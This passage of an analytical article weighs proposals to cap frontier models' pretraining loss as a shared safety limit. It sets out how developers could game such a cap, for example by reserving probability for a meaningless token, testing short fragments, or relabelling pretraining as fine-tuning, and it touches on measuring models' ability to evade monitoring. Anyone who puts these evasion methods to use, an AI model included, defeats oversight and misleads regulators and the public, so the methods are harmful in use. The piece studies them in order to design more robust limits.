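|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.525 |
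| 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.125 | 0.875 |

A loss of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale is roughly the level of GPT-4. With three-byte tokens, the equivalent model would seem to have already passed through the range of losses in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

Dividing by bytes fixes the problem. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that this adjustment was not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that the words "and other measurements" leave room for it, and the technical point seems settled. He objects to the approach to negotiation, because a company making a good-faith offer of a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

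The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer, for example, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old scale. Part of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would then come from the tokenizer change, which could make the old trend look too flat and exaggerate the later bend.

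Converting to bytes does not make losses comparable when companies use different texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is much more predictable than other code. Kaplan therefore says that readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. However, the choice of text can also affect the slopes. If half of one company's test is routine code that every model already predicts almost perfectly, its average loss will fall only half as fast as its loss on the rest of the test.

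A shared limit would need a shared test made of text that no developer has trained on. Ivanov's measurements show that such a test is practical for open models. For closed models, somebody would have to regularly write or collect new text, keep it secret, and run it through every company's base models with the same software.

### Raising the reported loss on purpose

Companies normally want the lowest possible loss, but a limit would give them a reason to report a higher one, which is fairly easy to do. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, argued that a developer could surely raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

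Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. A developer could inflate the loss more subtly by making the model reserve 5% of its probability at every step for a meaningless token. The probability of every real token then shrinks to 95% of what it was, which raises the loss by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a measured loss of 0.73. When using the model, the developer would block the meaningless token, which recovers the original model exactly.

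An inspector who could see all the output probabilities would catch that trick at once, but would find it harder to object to choices that have ordinary uses. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that developers can change the measured loss through how they organize training and format the evaluation. For example, Olsson and colleagues found that models predict tokens better late in a passage than early in it, so a company that tested short fragments of code instead of whole files could report a much higher loss for the same model.

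Developers could also exploit the boundary between pretraining and post-training. A developer could hold back its best code and mathematics, measure the loss, declare pretraining finished, and then train on the held-back data and call it fine-tuning. This would not look unusual, because some developers, such as the K2 Team, already fine-tune at great length. A workable rule would have to define which training the limit covers, whatever the developer calls it.

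Manheim replied to Stein-Perlman that perplexity is harder to game than most of the plausible alternatives, though a developer could trivially sabotage its own score. Both points seem right. Developers can also train a model to do worse on a benchmark, or test it badly, so any limit that rewards a weak result has this problem. But the proposed window is only 0.02 wide, and the dummy token alone moves the score by more than twice that.

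### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models would still improve if their loss stayed fixed. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. He adjusted their base models' losses for the tokenizer and fitted a straight-line formula:

ECI score = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

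The constant c, the yearly gain among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

Ivanov concludes that if this carries over to the leading companies, a limit on base-model loss could at most halve the speed of progress. He adds that half speed might be better than doing nothing, or even the right amount of slowing. The estimate covers a period when developers could improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Under a limit, they would presumably move people and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would speed up progress at a fixed loss.

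Progress could also slow down. Developers of open models often fine-tune them on the answers of stronger models, and if nobody could build a stronger base model, there would eventually be fewer strong models whose answers they could use. OpenAI's history suggests that this might take a long time, though. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being nearly three years apart, and almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

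Stein-Perlman objects more broadly to any limit on how capable a model may be, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held. Capabilities could then jump when it ended, or when a country outside the agreement stole the methods. He would rather limit computing power or, as a second choice, require delays before deployment. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, a serious problem for a proposal that depends on reaching a milestone. Manheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient, and would begin by stopping all training until developers agree on rules.

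A limit on compute has the opposite weakness. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given model, a compute limit lets the developer build a stronger model, while a limit on loss still applies at the same level of predictive performance. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law share this weakness. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who was not sure that perplexity is the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

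### Comparing finished models and stopping a run

Companies could use a shared loss measure to compare finished base models or to decide when to stop a training run. The evidence is better for comparing finished models, especially within one company. If OpenAI measures GPT-6.2 and its successor on the same held-out code with the same tokenizer, a large fall in loss is good evidence that the new base model is stronger. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within a family of models matters most at first, and that it is fine if the companies' numbers are not yet comparable. A fall of a certain size could trigger fuller testing before staff use the new model to help build the next one.

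Even an honest comparison of loss can put two models in the wrong order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favor the more accurate model, because it also rewards confidence. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 60% in nine out of ten predictions and 30% in the tenth, for a loss of 0.58. Another gives the correct token 90% in eight predictions and 30% in the other two, for a loss of 0.33. The second model has the lower loss, but it is right less often if some wrong token gets more than 30% wherever the correct one gets 30%. These effects may mostly average out over a large and varied text, but they are a good reason not to treat a difference of 0.01 in loss as decisive.

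Stopping a run is harder because the loss midway doesn't show where the run will end. Suppose that a 100-day run follows this curve, with constants invented for the example:

loss on day t = 0.60 + 0.10 × (t/100)^(−0.3)

The loss reaches 0.72 on day 54, 0.71 on day 73 and 0.70 on day 100. Because it falls slowly near the end, an alarm at 0.72 would give 46 days of warning before a limit of 0.70, but a measurement error of 0.005 would move the date of the crossing by about two weeks.

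Now suppose the developer lowers the learning rate over the last ten days, which reduces the loss by another 0.02. If the limit is 0.69, the run looks safe on day 90, at 0.703, but ends below the limit, at 0.68. Switching to better code late in the run could have a similar effect. The developer would know about both plans in advance, so a sensible rule would apply to the forecast final loss as well as the current one. Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints, as NVIDIA did, would give a rough preview of the effect of lowering the learning rate.

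A company that stops pretraining at the loss limit still has the model's weights. It can begin reinforcement learning the next day, which could turn a model like GPT-4o into one like o3. If the limit is meant to prevent dangerous abilities, it needs a second check during post-training.

### Other measures, and who would check them

According to oaoage, Kaplan proposes that developers track several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power.

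These measures are closer to the dangers that both companies describe. A limit that combined loss with a capability score of, say, 145 would have covered o3 as well as GPT-4.5. But these measures are also harder to measure precisely. In METR's October assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Capability scores also come late, because they depend on tests of post-trained models. Loss is available on any day of the run, so it would be useful as one part of such a set.

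No company has yet agreed to a specific limit. Pachocki thinks a company that slowed down alone would risk handing control of the technology to whoever did not. The Rupture Brief reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on November 30 that OpenAI had briefly paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The Rupture Brief also points out that neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's names an outside verifier, so each company would score itself on its own private code. Kaplan's post does call for evaluators embedded in the companies. Those evaluators could run a secret shared test on each base model and check that the model they tested is the one the company goes on to train.
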